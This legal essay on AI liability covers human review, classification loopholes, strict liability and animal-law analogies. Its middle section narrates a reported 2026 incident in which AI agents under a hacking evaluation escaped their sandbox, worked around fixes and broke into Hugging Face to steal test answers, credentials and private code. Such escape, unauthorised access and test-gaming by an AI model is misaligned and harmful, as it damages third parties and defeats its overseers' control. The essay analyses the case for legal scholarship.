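A passive tool is safer than an agent because a person decides what to do with its output, but that person may not be paying attention. A doctor who receives 200 recommendations a day might approve them all without opening any of the explanations. The American exemption does little to prevent this, because the statute requires the software to be intended to let the doctor review the basis for its advice, and software can meet that requirement even if nobody reads its explanations.

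The European Commission is stricter and does not let a provider make its system low-risk simply by requiring a person to sign off. When software compares finished decisions with earlier ones, any human review that follows must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the software must flag each discrepancy and give the reviewer information about it.

The Future of Life Institute bill has the most practical test, although it applies to general models, not exempt tools. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the people supervising it had the information, authority and time to stop it. A control that is impractical to use does not protect the developer. An auditor could apply the same test to a claim that a system is passive, for instance by planting known errors in a trial run and counting how many the reviewers catch.

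### Labels chosen to qualify

Companies also have a reason to describe their products as more limited than they are, much as a car maker may prefer to claim a lower level of automation. The EU exemption looks especially vulnerable to this because a system's classification depends on the purpose its own provider assigns to it.

The European Commission would consider everything a provider says about its product, including manuals, advertisements and contracts. A clause in the terms of service that forbids high-risk uses does not protect a provider whose sales material promotes them. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring system into modules and calling each one preparatory, because the Commission would judge the modules together. It would treat the linked parts of an agent the same way. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but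 they have to find it first, which the register can help them do.

The model bill depends less on labels, because it defines an AI model's breadth by what the model can do. If a company sells a general chat model only as an airline's booking assistant, the single-task exclusion should not apply, because the company did not design the model exclusively for that task.

### Later modification

A tool that was narrow, passive or weak enough to be exempt at release may not stay that way. The European Commission explains that under the AI Act, a customer who gives an exempt system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. The Center for Humane Technology would likewise treat a business that materially changes a model as its developer.

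The Future of Life Institute bill has the opposite presumption, that the original developer of a covered model remains responsible. To rebut it, the developer must prove that somebody else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such a change. Whether a model is general enough to be covered also depends partly on what it can do after fine-tuning.

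Turning the protein predictor into an agent would take so much new work that whoever did it should bear the responsibility. A chat model needs only a short program around it to become one, and any developer should expect customers to write that program, so its developer should stay responsible. Aguirre's phrase "modest modification" separates these two cases well enough, but he does not say how much work counts as modest. A usable standard would need a figure, such as the number of days a skilled engineer would take.

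## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the law of abnormally dangerous activities

Aguirre wants legislatures to impose strict liability for systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable. Judges could impose some of that liability without new legislation by treating some AI work as an abnormally dangerous activity. An incident in July 2026 offers a way to test that idea. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

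### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. On July 8, agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in internal software. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

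Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own commands on parts of its production systems, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including a file from a user's account. As far as Hugging Face could establish, they did not tamper with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not say how much any of this cost. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in updates to its first public statement that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. Neither company reported any physical injury.

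The two companies' dates differ slightly. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's analysis, puts the attack between July 9 and July 13 and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on July 11. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its agents until July 20, nine days after the start date it gives, and it told the public on July 21.

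But OpenAI had received warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that its staff, speaking at a security conference in August, traced the behavior back to May, when researchers had given models tasks that should have been impossible inside the sandbox. By late May some agents had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. A second alert, on July 5, led responders to discover that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI took that software offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

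### From a reservoir to a railroad car

The legal doctrine began with another escape, of water from a reservoir, in the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner, had the reservoir built on land above old mine workings. His contractors found disused shafts and did not seal them properly. When they filled the reservoir, the water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, since he had hired competent people and did not know about the shafts, but the English courts held him liable. Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that someone who collects a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

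This case appeals to lawyers thinking about the breach because the facts are similar. OpenAI, for its own purposes, built something likely to do mischief and kept it in a container. It escaped through a flaw the company didn't know about and harmed another company. The staff who saw the June alert resemble the contractors in the case.

Modern American courts do not apply *Rylands* directly, though. Many of them look to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes for courts to follow if they choose. Section 519 of the Second Restatement (1977) makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm to people, land or chattels (movable property), even if that person took the utmost care. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous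 in the first place. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

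A judge, not a jury, weighs these factors. No single one settles the matter, and an activity does not have to satisfy them all.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces the list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and social value no longer count as separate factors.

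*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a 1990 federal appeals court decision, best explains the role of care. A chemical company had shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, in a railroad tank car. The car leaked in a rail yard just outside Chicago, and the authorities evacuated about 3,000 people. The railroad that ran the yard had to pay almost a million dollars for the cleanup, and it sued the shipper under strict liability.

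Judge Richard Posner ruled against the railroad on that claim. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained tank car, so somebody's carelessness must have caused the leak, and the threat of negligence suits is enough to make people maintain tank cars. On this view, strict liability is for accidents that care would not have prevented, where the only way to reduce the danger is to do less of the activity or do it somewhere else. Posner also stressed that the law asks whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, not whether a substance is. The shipper's activity was sending a chemical by rail, and the chemical's deadliness did not by itself make that activity abnormally dangerous.

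### The six factors applied to the breach

If Hugging Face sued, the judge would first have to define OpenAI's activity. "Developing AI" is too broad, because it includes the protein-structure predictor. A more accurate description, and the one that would help Hugging Face most, is something like "testing a highly capable agent's hacking ability with its safeguards off".

Described that way, the activity seems to carry a high risk, because the evaluation prompted the models to attack computer systems and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. The harm could also be great. Hugging Face lost confidential files and much staff time, but similar agents might have searched a hospital's network for their answers. A court considers the harm an activity tends to cause as well as the harm it caused on one occasion.

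Both factors concern harm to people, land or chattels, but copying a file leaves the original in place. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the machines nor impaired their functioning. Hugging Face could answer that it had to rebuild some of its machines. That might satisfy a sympathetic judge under the Second Restatement, but the Third Restatement's requirement of physical harm would be harder to meet. Neither version obviously covers the stolen code, which may well be the larger loss.

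The factor about care is more evenly balanced than it looks. OpenAI's own account is strong evidence that better care would have prevented the breach. The company concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. Under Posner's reasoning, the breach is like the leak from the tank car, and the proper claim is negligence. The Third Restatement poses a further difficulty for Hugging Face, because its test is whether danger would remain if everyone, including the victim, took care. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which Hugging Face has since fixed, and used credentials that its users had left exposed.

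After the July 5 alert, however, OpenAI's responders found the intrusion, understood part of it, and blocked the routes they knew about. The agents found another route within three days. A leaking tank car does not adapt to repairs in this way. If agents keep getting around the defenses of careful companies, the risk that remains despite reasonable care may turn out to be large. One incident, at a company that had missed several warnings, is not enough to establish that.

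The common-usage factor favors Hugging Face if the judge describes the activity narrowly, because very few companies run their most capable AI agents against hacking tests with the safeguards off. If the judge instead describes it as "using AI agents", the factor favors OpenAI, since many companies do that.

The factor about place was developed for physical sites such as quarries and warehouses. A court would consider, for instance, whether a company blasted in a desert or in a city. For AI testing, the closest equivalent to a desert is a computer with no network connection. OpenAI ran its tests on a research network where the sandboxes could fetch software packages through an internal service, and the agents used that service to get out. A judge could reasonably call this the wrong place, though this is again a complaint about carelessness.

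The social value of the tests favors OpenAI. It runs them to learn what a model can do before release and to choose safeguards, and the public benefits when companies do this. Hugging Face could reply that a better-isolated test would have had the same value.

A judge weighing the factors together would probably reject strict liability and leave Hugging Face with a negligence claim, because the loss was mostly not physical and the evidence of carelessness is strong enough to support that claim.

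### The same factors applied to the driverless taxi

If the test taxi hit a cyclist, the harm would be physical and potentially fatal, so she would not face Hugging Face's main obstacle to strict liability. Her strict liability claim would probably still fail, because careful engineering can reduce the taxi's risk at least to that of ordinary driving. Public roads are also the right place for a taxi, and it is obviously valuable to passengers.

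The remaining factor is common usage. Driving is a standard example of a dangerous activity that isn't subject to strict liability because almost everybody does it. Driving with nobody at the wheel is still unusual in most places, so the cyclist would want the judge to treat it as a separate activity. Aviation is the closest precedent. The first Restatement, from the 1930s, classed flying as ultrahazardous, the older term for abnormally dangerous. As flying became safer and more common, most courts moved to negligence. It would be harder to get driverless taxis classed as abnormally dangerous than it was for early airplanes, because driverless taxis do something people already do every day.

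So under this doctrine, autonomy matters only when it prevents careful control. The taxi drives without a person directing each step and still belongs with ordinary cars. In *Guille v. Swan*, an 1822 New York case that Posner discussed, a balloonist landed in a vegetable garden and had to pay for all the damage, including the crops trampled by the crowd that rushed to see him. He could not steer, so no amount of skill would have let him choose where to land. The test coding agent resembles the balloon only if its developer has no reliable way to keep it on its task.

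Generality counts both for and against strict liability. It makes an agent's behavior harder to foresee, so reasonable care removes less of the risk. But a general model is also useful to many people, and both its common use and its value weigh against strict liability. A rare, narrow and dangerous system, such as the virology program from the earlier sections, therefore fits the doctrine better than a popular general assistant does. Aguirre's safe harbors would instead favor the narrow system, which could claim one because it is narrow, while a general assistant would have to qualify on some other ground.

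### The case for extending the doctrine

Several legal scholars think courts should extend the doctrine anyway. Gabriel Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027) argues for strict liability for advanced AI. The main argument is that a jury in a negligence trial can decide whether a developer skipped a known precaution, such as a standard safety test, but is much less able to decide whether the company should have built the system at all, because nobody yet has a reliable way to make a highly capable model do only what its developer intends. If the known precautions are inadequate, a developer can take all of them, impose a serious risk on everyone else and still win in court. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the remaining risk.

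Weil also suggests that foundation models, the general models behind most current AI products, might be subject to a stricter standard than narrow models. That would bring the doctrine closer to Aguirre's scheme.

Renee Henson's 2024 article, *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, defends a more limited proposal, strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI models. This would not impose strict liability for every bad chatbot answer, but it also would not help Hugging Face, whose losses were serious but nowhere near catastrophic.

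Both proposals face obstacles under the six factors. The doctrine developed from cases about water, dynamite and poison, and it protects against harm to people's bodies and tangible property. AI is now in everyday use, which counts against calling it uncommon. No established line of decisions treats software as abnormally dangerous, so the first ruling to do so would probably be appealed.

The common-usage obstacle may be the weakest of these in principle. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in 2018 that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake, because common activities can injure bystanders too. But a trial judge still has to apply the restriction, and the Third Restatement made it one of only two requirements. The physical-harm obstacle is more serious for AI agents, because much of what they can damage is money and data.

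### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main rule for general models, objects that strict liability would reach too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming exceptionally well. A beginner learns from it, then uses his new skills to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model only taught him to program. Ramakrishnan expects almost every court to reject that result.

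A general model makes this problem worse than a narrow one does. The developer of a diagnostic program can list most of the ways someone might misuse it, but the developer of a model that can discuss anything cannot, and so will have difficulty buying insurance against them. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a manufacturer of sound component parts. Courts have been reluctant to hold such manufacturers strictly liable when another company builds the parts into a defective product, partly because nobody could insure against every product that might contain them. Weil and Ramakrishnan draw opposite conclusions from the same fact about general models.

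Ramakrishnan's other objection, about benefits that the developer cannot charge for, applies to individual answers as well as to the decision to release a model. Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people who ask this have a good reason, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it has reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

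Weil responds that the government should subsidize the useful kinds of AI development and keep strict liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a grant to the company does not change what it gains or loses by answering a particular medical question. Only a subsidy for that type of answer would, and no agency could run such a detailed system of payments. This is a good reply for chatbots, where the same sentence can help one user and harm another.

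Ramakrishnan also considers a narrower rule that would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens without human help, but points out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A company that sells dynamite, for example, is not usually liable for its customers' blasting. Most AI developers sell access to their models, so even the narrower rule would often not apply to them.

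But these objections have little force against Hugging Face's claim. No outsider misused the model. OpenAI was using its own agents, not selling them, and one of the two models was a prototype that no customer could have bought. Strict liability for hacking tests would not make chatbots refuse questions about medicine. It might lead companies to isolate their tests better, though it would be a real loss if they ran fewer tests instead. Most of Ramakrishnan's criticism would therefore not apply to a rule limited to the internal testing of dangerous capabilities, but the doctrine's focus on physical harm and Posner's point about care would still be obstacles.

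### A malfunction rule within negligence

Ramakrishnan would instead help victims by changing negligence law in two ways. The first would make carelessness easier to prove. American courts already let juries infer carelessness without direct evidence from some accidents that rarely happen when people are careful, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passerby. He would treat a clear malfunction by an AI model the same way, so the victim would not need expert testimony about how the company trained or tested it.

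He offers several definitions of a malfunction. A model might count as malfunctioning if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate legal wrong, such as fraud) if a person did it. It might also count if it violates society's clear expectations about safety or acts against its developer's specific intentions. He also mentions a stronger version of the rule, under which the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

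The breach fits all three definitions. A person who broke into a company's servers and took its private code would commit a crime. The public surely expects a hacking test to stay inside the laboratory. On the third definition, OpenAI has called the agents' actions unintended. It might argue that the models did what it asked, since the evaluation told them to find and exploit weaknesses, but it meant the weaknesses in the test.

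The second change concerns what kinds of loss count. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, so Hugging Face might otherwise lose before a court considered whether OpenAI was careless. Ramakrishnan would recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do. OpenAI never released the research model, so a court would have to extend this duty to agents that a company uses internally. He would presumably agree, because he wants liability rules to cover internal use and cites the breach as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble outside.

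The second change would matter much more to Hugging Face than the first. OpenAI has published the dates of its own missed warnings, so Hugging Face hardly needs help proving carelessness, but it lacks a clear right to compensation for stolen data and lost working time. The malfunction rule would be more useful to a small firm that an agent had damaged in the same way, if the developer had published nothing and the firm could not afford experts to reconstruct what went wrong.

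Even with both changes, OpenAI could ask the court to reduce any award because of the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and it could still argue that it had been reasonably careful. The second defense would be more likely to succeed if a future escape happened through a flaw that nobody had been warned about. In that case, the choice between negligence and strict liability would decide who paid.

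### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Hugging Face has cooperated with OpenAI's investigation, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lawsuit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claims that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime law and its law against unfair business practices, and that responding to the incident diverted the nonprofit's work and resources. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorized access, which would work more like a safety rule than like compensation.

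LASST's main theory is almost the opposite of strict liability. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, so carelessness is not enough. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or by willfully ignoring what was happening. The alerts in June and early July will matter but may not be enough to prove this, because they showed staff that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

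LASST also relies on a California statute that took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute does not impose a heavier duty on a company because its agent was autonomous. The plaintiff still has to prove knowledge, carelessness or whatever else the underlying claim requires.

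OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News reports up to early October 2026 mentioned no ruling. A decision on these claims would not settle whether testing such agents is abnormally dangerous, because the court can rule for or against LASST without addressing that question.

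## Wild and domestic animals as a model for AI liability

An animal is property that moves and acts by itself, so judges had to decide who pays for the harm it does centuries before the same question arose for machines. English common law made owners strictly liable for animals that were wild by nature, and for tame ones that they knew to be vicious. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that the owner of wild animals must "at his peril, keep them up safe from doing hurt". A Missouri court repeated his words in 1857, according to vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016). Justice Blackburn later applied the phrase "at his peril" to a reservoir.

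### Tigers and known biters

The Third Restatement keeps both rules, in sections reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. Under section 22, anyone who owns or possesses a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Because the definition depends on the category, a tiger raised by hand since birth is still a wild animal. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), requires the plaintiff to prove only that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

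Section 23 covers the other animals, such as dogs and horses. Their owner is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the particular animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category. The harm must also come from that tendency. If a dog known to bite strangers runs under a bicycle instead, section 23 does not apply, and the cyclist would have to prove negligence. The Washington Court of Appeals noted in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) that negligence is the usual rule for a domestic animal that is not abnormally dangerous.

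Lawyers often call this the one-bite rule, because the owner learns of the danger from the first bite. Dog Bite Law's *Criticism of the One Bite Rule* dates it to English judges of the 1600s and criticizes it for giving owners no reason to be vigilant until somebody got hurt. Some American states have dropped the rule for dogs. FindLaw explains that owners in those states must pay if the victim was allowed to be where the bite happened, regardless of what the owner knew.

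The Restatement puts these sections in the same chapter as abnormally dangerous activities, but it does not derive them all from one principle. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes the drafters' admission that tort law has "no single rule of strict liability", only a range of specific doctrines. A judge who made an AI developer liable on the model of section 22 would therefore be extending a rule about animals, because there is no general rule about things that act by themselves.

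### The horse on the Exeter road

England and Wales have put their version into a statute, the *Animals Act 1971*. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. A species that rarely hurts anyone can therefore still count as dangerous. The keeper of an animal from such a species is strictly liable for the damage it causes, even if he did not know it was dangerous. He has only a few defenses, such as that the victim was wholly at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk.

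For every other species, the keeper is strictly liable if three conditions hold. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. The danger must come from characteristics that are not normal in the species, or are normal only "at particular times or in particular circumstances". The keeper must also have known about those characteristics.

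The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the second condition in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and fled about a mile to a main road, where one of them ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the owners, the Henleys, had not been negligent about the fencing. The horse was not unusual either, since any horse may bolt when it is frightened enough.

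The Henleys lost by three votes to two, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported. Horses do not normally crash through fences, but they do when they panic, and the Henleys knew that. Lord Nicholls contrasted this with a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. A cow's weight is dangerous at all times, he explained in a passage quoted in the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, so the strict rule might not apply.

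American law would probably have favored the Henleys, because section 23 requires a tendency abnormal for the category, and bolting is normal for horses. Lord Nicholls saw a case for making people bear the risk of keeping an animal they know can be dangerous, and also a case for expecting everyone to accept the ordinary risks of common animals. He left that choice to Parliament. In 2008, a member of Parliament introduced a bill to narrow the strict rule (Hansard, 2008), and the government consulted on changes the next year. Mulheron (2016) found in *Liability for Animals* that no legislation had followed.

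### Working animals in Germany

Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes keepers strictly liable for damage caused by their animals, with one exception. In LawEuro's English text, a keeper is not liable if the animal is domestic and serves his occupation, economic activity or subsistence, and either he supervised it with reasonable care or such care would not have prevented the damage. The keeper must prove this. Lifescape Project, a conservation organization, gives farm animals, working horses, shepherd dogs and guide dogs as examples of these "useful" animals. Keepers of all other animals, called "luxury" animals, remain strictly liable.

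A shepherd and a pet owner can therefore face different rules for the same breed of dog. In Germany, the Henleys' case would have depended on whether they kept the horse for work or pleasure. Von Danwitz (2016), in *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB*, argues that the criteria in § 833 are no longer convincing and that the section needs reform.

They would suit AI even less. Nearly all powerful AI systems earn money for somebody, so a large company's agent would get the lenient rule and a hobbyist's the strict one, although the company can do more damage and buy insurance more easily. But the German exception usefully requires keepers to prove that they took care. Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule would place the same burden on AI developers.

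### A class of systems or a record of danger

Animal liability laws mostly grade animals by kind or by known propensity. If AI were graded by kind, a legislature would define a class, such as autonomous general systems, and make developers strictly liable for harm caused by any system in it. Aguirre's liability proposal works this way, with high capability as a further condition. If AI were graded by known propensity, a developer would be liable only for ordinary negligence until tests or accidents showed that its particular model was dangerous, and strictly liable after that.

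If a class has clear boundaries, a developer can know before building anything whether a class rule will apply. Animal species have clear boundaries, and an animal never changes species, but AI capabilities come in degrees. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own. If a court treats that model as abnormally dangerous, it must then decide how to classify a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, and another that finds them only in simple code. He sees no principled way to draw the line except by judging how much risk each model poses and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which negligence law already does.

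A class rule also needs a way to move systems out of the strict class. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003) suggests that strict liability is justified partly because the public knows little about exotic animals and their keepers know more. On that reasoning, the test taxi could start in the strict class and leave it after years of ordinary use, once other road users had learned how it behaves. A legislature could schedule a review of the classification instead of waiting for judges to recognize the change.

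Grading by propensity avoids the need to define a class of dangerous systems, but under section 23 a court still has to choose a category for comparison. If all leading agents sometimes try to break out of a test environment when given an impossible task, a developer could argue that its agent is normal. The victim would answer that the right comparison is with software in general, or with coding agents that don't try to break out. Animal law has a similar difficulty with subgroups. A comment to section 23, quoted by the Washington Court of Appeals, suggests that courts might in future consider whether one sex of a species is unusually dangerous.

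The English rule deals with this better. After *Mirvahedy*, a keeper cannot escape liability by showing that any horse would have done the same, so a developer could not escape it by showing that every rival's model behaves just as badly under pressure. Liability would depend on whether the developer knew about the behaviour. The Act also treats the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal as the keeper's own. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could not have argued that only its researchers, and not its managers, had seen agents getting out of the sandbox in May.

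### When a test counts as the first bite

Dog owners learn about their dogs by living with them, but an AI developer often has to pay for tests to find out what its model does in rare situations. Under a known-propensity rule, the results can also expose the developer to liability, because it then knows about any dangerous tendencies the tests reveal.

Suppose two companies sell coding agents with the same hidden flaw, which gives each agent a 2 percent chance per year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year per agent. Victims who have to prove negligence win, say, 30 percent of the time, so each company can expect to pay $300,000 a year.

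One of the companies tests its agent and discovers the flaw. It is then strictly liable, and its expected bill rises to $1 million a year. If its engineers halve the danger, the bill falls to $500,000. The public is safer, but the company still pays $200,000 a year more than the one that didn't test, plus the cost of the tests. Under these assumptions, testing reduces its liability only if the repair removes more than 70 percent of the danger.

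The words "has reason to know" in section 23 help only a little. In the Restatements, they cover conclusions a person should draw from facts he already has, and don't require him to look for more. Customer complaints about deleted files would give the second company reason to know, but an empty test log would not. A court might find a company negligent for not testing, and if courts always did, the penalty for testing would disappear. But they are unlikely to do so before the industry agrees on which tests a careful company runs.

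A legislature could fix the problem by requiring the tests, or by treating a developer that skips a recognized test as if it knew what the test would have shown. Grading systems by kind would also fix it, since a tiger's keeper is liable regardless of what the keeper has learned about the animal. But all of these remedies require lawmakers to decide in advance which systems are worth worrying about, which the propensity rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

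### Scholars for and against the analogy

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, would apply the rules for animals, particularly dogs, to AI generally. The argument is that businesses could foresee what they might owe and courts could use existing precedents. Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* also compares robots to animals. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) credits the comparison with avoiding debates about definitions and levels of autonomy, though a law with several tiers cannot avoid them.

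Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, gives the most developed recent version of the animal model in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He grades agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a responsible party controls them. An airline chatbot that offers a customer an unauthorized discount is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and has an obvious owner. A military AI system is a pit bull, because it is dangerous but has an owner. An agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code is a fox, and an ownerless agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets is a wolf.

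Weinstock's wolf has no owner, so the victim has nobody to sue. Section 22 of the Restatement applies only when somebody owns or possesses the animal. It therefore raises the liability of a person the victim can already identify, whereas Weinstock is mainly concerned with agents for which there may be no such person.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio rejected the analogy between robots and animals in 2018. They agree that makers and owners should be liable for what robots do, but would treat robots as somewhat unpredictable manufactured products. They argue that people write a robot's software and fully understand its circuits, while an animal's owner can only train a naturally occurring creature. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the philosopher John Danaher replies that breeders have shaped domestic animals for generations, that no member of a robotics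 team understands the whole machine, and that some of its software is opaque to everybody. His reply is stronger now because engineers train today's models on data instead of writing their behavior line by line.

Other critics prefer a different comparison. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) that AI is more like an employee, whose employer has to pay for wrongs committed on the job. She too wants strict liability, and uses an escaped tiger to explain it in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, though she admits that her position is not currently popular. Herbosch argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that AI agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects to applying the standard for "lion tamers" to all AI harms.

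### Developers, copies and strays

Johnson and Verdicchio are right that AI systems, unlike tigers, are designed, and Danaher's reply does not resolve this difference. Animal law places liability almost entirely on the keeper because nobody designed the animal. An AI system also has a developer, often with several companies between the developer and the user. In the earlier example of the burst pipes, the landlord was the agent's keeper in the ordinary sense. He decided what it could control and could have switched it off, much as a dog owner chooses the leash and the fence. But he could not change how it weighed a gas bill against a frozen pipe, while the developer could, at least partly. Ramakrishnan notes that developers now have substantial, though imperfect, control over how their models behave, through further training and through written principles that help generate the training data.

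The animal rules therefore suit the landlord better than the developer. A developer has more control over its agent than any dog owner has over a dog, so there is reason to judge its design choices as well as its supervision. The analogy is strongest when the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests, and so is both designer and keeper.

The propensity rule mostly works better for AI than for animals because models are copied. One dog's bite is little evidence about the neighbor's dog, but if one copy of a model deletes a customer's backups, every copy may do the same in the same situation. The first accident anywhere should therefore put the developer on notice about every copy, giving it one free bite per model instead of one per customer. However, a developer could release a slightly changed version and claim that the new model has a clean record. Courts would need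 to presume that a known tendency carries over until the developer shows that it is gone.

The analogy holds up best in making a keeper responsible for something he does not direct. The Henleys paid, although they neither frightened the horse nor left a gate open, because they had chosen to keep it and knew how horses behave. Someone who sets an agent to work for his own benefit is in much the same position, and the agent's independence is a poor reason to make a stranger bear the loss.

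The Animals Act also has a rule for strays that AI law could borrow almost unchanged. If an animal stops belonging to anyone, its last keeper remains responsible until somebody else becomes its keeper. Weinstock worries about agents that people start and then forget, which he compares to stray dogs. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned AI-controlled machines, such as delivery robots, with the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. Under the English rule, a person could not escape liability by abandoning a running agent. The victim would still have to find that person, which may be impossible if the agent has delegated its work through many layers of other agents. Weinstock suggests the equivalent of a dog collar, which would identify an agent's owner. A bank's website, for example, could refuse entry to any agent without one.

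## Model laws and bills on developer liability

Recent American proposals on AI liability mostly hold the developer responsible first, whereas animal law starts with the keeper. The proposals differ in how much a victim has to prove, and only some treat autonomous or general systems differently from other software.

### Aguirre's liability rules

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes the strictest rules. The law would classify building or running a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to weigh the six factors. Unless the developer had a safe harbor, a victim could recover damages without proving carelessness or a defect. Liability would also be joint and several.

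Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. This is meant to deter them when damages against the company would have little effect. A company that would go bankrupt after a $5 billion accident loses no more from a $500 billion one, but its managers could still lose their own savings and freedom. Their savings would do little to compensate the victims.

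Aguirre would therefore also let courts order a company to stop work that clearly endangers the public. This is his only liability rule that can prevent a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

### The Frontier AI Product Liability Act

The Future of Life Institute took a milder approach in its model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill builds on products liability, which most states already have, and classifies an AI model as a product even if a company delivers it as an online service. Some courts have been moving toward the same view without a statute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let a products liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot.

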